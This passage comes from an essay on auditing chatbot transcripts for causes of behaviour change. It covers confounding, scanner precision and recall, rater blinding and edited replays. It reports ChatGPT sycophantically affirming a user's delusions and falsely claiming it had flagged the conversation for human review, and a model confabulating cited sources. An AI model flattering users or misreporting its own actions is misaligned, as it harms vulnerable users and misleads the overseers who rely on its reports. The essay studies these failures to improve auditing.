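Suppose the researcher with 1,000 chats had perfect labels and found shifts in 60% of the frustrated chats and 10% of the others. Frustration might still have had no effect. Say that 250 of the 300 frustrated users also gave an instruction such as "just give me the code", and nobody else did. If behavior shifts in 70% of chats with the instruction and 10% of chats without it, whether or not the user is frustrated, the result is exactly the same:

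| Chats | Number | Shift rate | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration and the instruction | 250 | 70% | 175 |
| Frustration only | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Neither | 700 | 10% | 70 |

Labeling instructions as well as frustration would expose this problem, because the 50 frustrated users who gave no instruction have the same shift rate as everyone else. But if all 300 frustrated users had given the instruction, this comparison would be impossible. The researcher also has to think of every alternative cause in advance and label it.

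Users also react to the model's replies, so if the whole chat has a single label, a user's frustration may look like a possible cause of the model's behavior when it was an effect. Labeling each message and keeping the order would catch some of these cases, though users often complain several turns after a problem begins.

Finding an instruction doesn't show that it caused the change. A search for "just give me" would find the request at turn 3 of the coding conversation even if the assistant had already stopped giving warnings by turn 2. A search can also miss the cause, which may contain no word that anyone would think to search for. A dozen bare replies contain no complaint or instruction, and researchers have used edited replays to trace errors to details as innocuous as a parameter's name. In a spoken conversation, frustration may be audible in the voice but missing from the transcript.

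Moore and colleagues found several patterns that have more than one possible explanation. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. The chatbot may have been responding to the user, or the two may already have been deep in a romantic role-play that would have continued without that message. Messages with romantic interest from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, which the researchers present as a correlation. People who enjoy such role-play may just talk longer.

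Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the cause may not avoid these problems, because models readily supply links that the transcript lacks. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave models the logs of agents doing simulated banking tasks and asked which earlier records the agent had cited for an action. The agents cited records by codes such as "in-3", and in some versions the researchers withheld the table showing which record each code meant. In 28 cases, nobody could establish the answer without that table. Anthropic's Sonnet model named a source anyway in 26 of them, and in 22 cases its answer happened to match the full record.

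Anyone who checked only whether the answers were correct would have counted those 22 as successes. This test was also easier than finding a cause, because the full logs showed which record the agent had cited, while no log shows which message made an assistant drop its warnings. A model asked to find that message will probably name one, and the transcript may contain nothing to check its answer against.

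### One case, a million words long

A very long transcript has the same limits. In May 2025, over nearly a month of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission.

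*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks, after realizing that he had been misled, asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI's confirmation shows that it was false. This one case is enough to prove that ChatGPT can make false claims about what it has done.

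Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to study users' emotional well-being. The news site Futurism reported that they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. According to the article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, the agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, too small to change the finding that the classifier flagged most of the messages.

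The 85% figure is much harder to interpret as evidence about the spiral. If the classifier also flagged 80% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations, Brooks's case would be unusual mainly for its length and subject. If it flagged 20%, something about this user or this conversation probably mattered. The percentage also depends on the classifier's precision, which a researcher would have to measure on conversations like this one.

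Even with a good comparison, labels couldn't show why ChatGPT kept agreeing. Brooks may have welcomed the agreement or asked for it, the earlier grand claims may have made later ones more likely, or ChatGPT may have been inclined to agree with nearly anyone. All of these could be true at once, and they are hard to separate in a single record. Moore and colleagues' larger collection has a similar problem. Their scanner found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but every participant reported harm, so there is no comparison with heavy users who weren't harmed.

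Adler's analysis would be a good starting point for a replay. An experimenter could choose several messages in which Brooks made a new claim, then have the same model answer each one with the full history, with the history but without his praise, and in a fresh chat. If the model agreed equally often in all three cases, the million words of earlier conversation wouldn't be needed to explain the agreement. But this requires the version of ChatGPT that Brooks used, which an outside researcher may not be able to run. ChatGPT can also store memories about a user, and an exported transcript may not show which ones the model received.

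### An audit that would hold up

Keyword searches and scanners are still useful for deciding which conversations to study. A defensible audit could combine them with labeling and replay as follows:

1. Define directives, implicit feedback and the behavior change, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Run the scanner on every conversation.
3. Draw random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and have two people label them independently.
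4. Report the scanner's precision and recall, with intervals, and the agreement between the raters.
5. Replay a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with and without the suspected cause.

Recall can't be estimated without a sample of the unflagged conversations, which is easy to skip because most of it will be uninteresting. In the invented example, the keyword search left 997 chats unflagged. Labeling 100 of them would have taken an hour or two and prevented the false conclusion, because it would have turned up about 30 frustrated users, implying that the search had missed about 300.

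Measuring a good scanner takes more work because it misses few cases. The language-model classifier left 611 chats unflagged and missed 12 frustrated users. A sample of 100 unflagged chats would contain about two of them, and the 95% interval for the share of unflagged chats that were misses would run from about 0.2% to 7%. If the 288 correct flags are known, recall could be anywhere from 87% to over 99%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question, and chose a quarter of the data in their own example.

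Dubois and colleagues recommend that raters not know the scanner's results or what the researcher expects to find. For this question, the raters also shouldn't know whether the model's behavior changed. Someone who knows that the assistant dropped its warnings at turn 8 might easily read annoyance into a neutral message at turn 7. To prevent this, one pair of raters can label the user's messages in transcripts that stop before the change, and another pair can label the model's replies.

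It also helps to run a keyword search and a language-model scanner on the same conversations and read the ones on which they disagree. Keywords work well for fixed text, such as the "command not found" message a computer prints when a program is missing. The researcher should measure precision and recall again after changing the scanner's model, and preferably also after moving to conversations with a new chatbot or in another language, where people and models may express the same thing differently.

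Replaying a conversation with part of it edited tests whether that part caused the behavior change. In flagged conversations, the experimenter can neutralize the complaint and leave any instruction in place. In unflagged ones, it makes sense to also replace the model's earlier replies, since these conversations are the most likely to contain a cause that no scanner was built to detect. Both groups need unedited reruns for comparison, and regenerating every reply after the edit will capture effects that build up over several turns.

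The number of replies needn't be an obstacle, at least for a large company. OpenAI had five of its models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, or about half a million replies in total, and used one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade them for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior. OpenAI was estimating how often its models misbehave and didn't need to edit the conversations, but an audit could use the same approach with edited copies. Testing fifty flagged and fifty unflagged conversations, with two versions of each and 100 samples per version, would take only 20,000 final replies.

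In the invented example, replay could use the classifier's labels to distinguish the two explanations for the shifts. If frustration caused the whole difference between 60% and 10%, neutralizing it would lower the shift rate by about 37 points in the flagged chats and 1 point in the unflagged ones. Weighted by group size, that is 15 points overall, or 150 of the 250 shifts. If the instruction caused the difference instead, neutralizing the frustration would change almost nothing in either group, even though the audit's labels would be the same in both cases.
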